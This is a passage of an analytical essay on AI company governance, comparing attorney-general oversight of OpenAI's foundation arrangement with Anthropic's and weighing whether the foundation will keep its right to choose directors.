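OpenAI's arrangement has one protection that Anthropic's lacks, because attorneys general with a legal duty to protect charitable assets oversee it. The company must notify them of significant governance changes, and they can sue if it breaks its commitments. The people inside the company therefore can't waive the terms by agreeing among themselves, as NTIA and ICANN could when they extended their contract. But the attorneys general are elected, and a successor might care less about the agreement or give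 more weight to the company's jobs and taxes.

It is uncertain whether the foundation will keep its right to choose the group's directors. OpenAI has changed its basic structure twice in ten years and attempted a larger change, each time mainly because it needed capital. Another large need for capital or a dispute between the foundation and investors could reopen the question. The right would probably last if the foundation's board gained a majority of directors with no role in the business, or if the attorneys general successfully enforced one of the conditions. It would probably not last if the attorneys general let the company weaken the conditions in return for a larger payment to charity.
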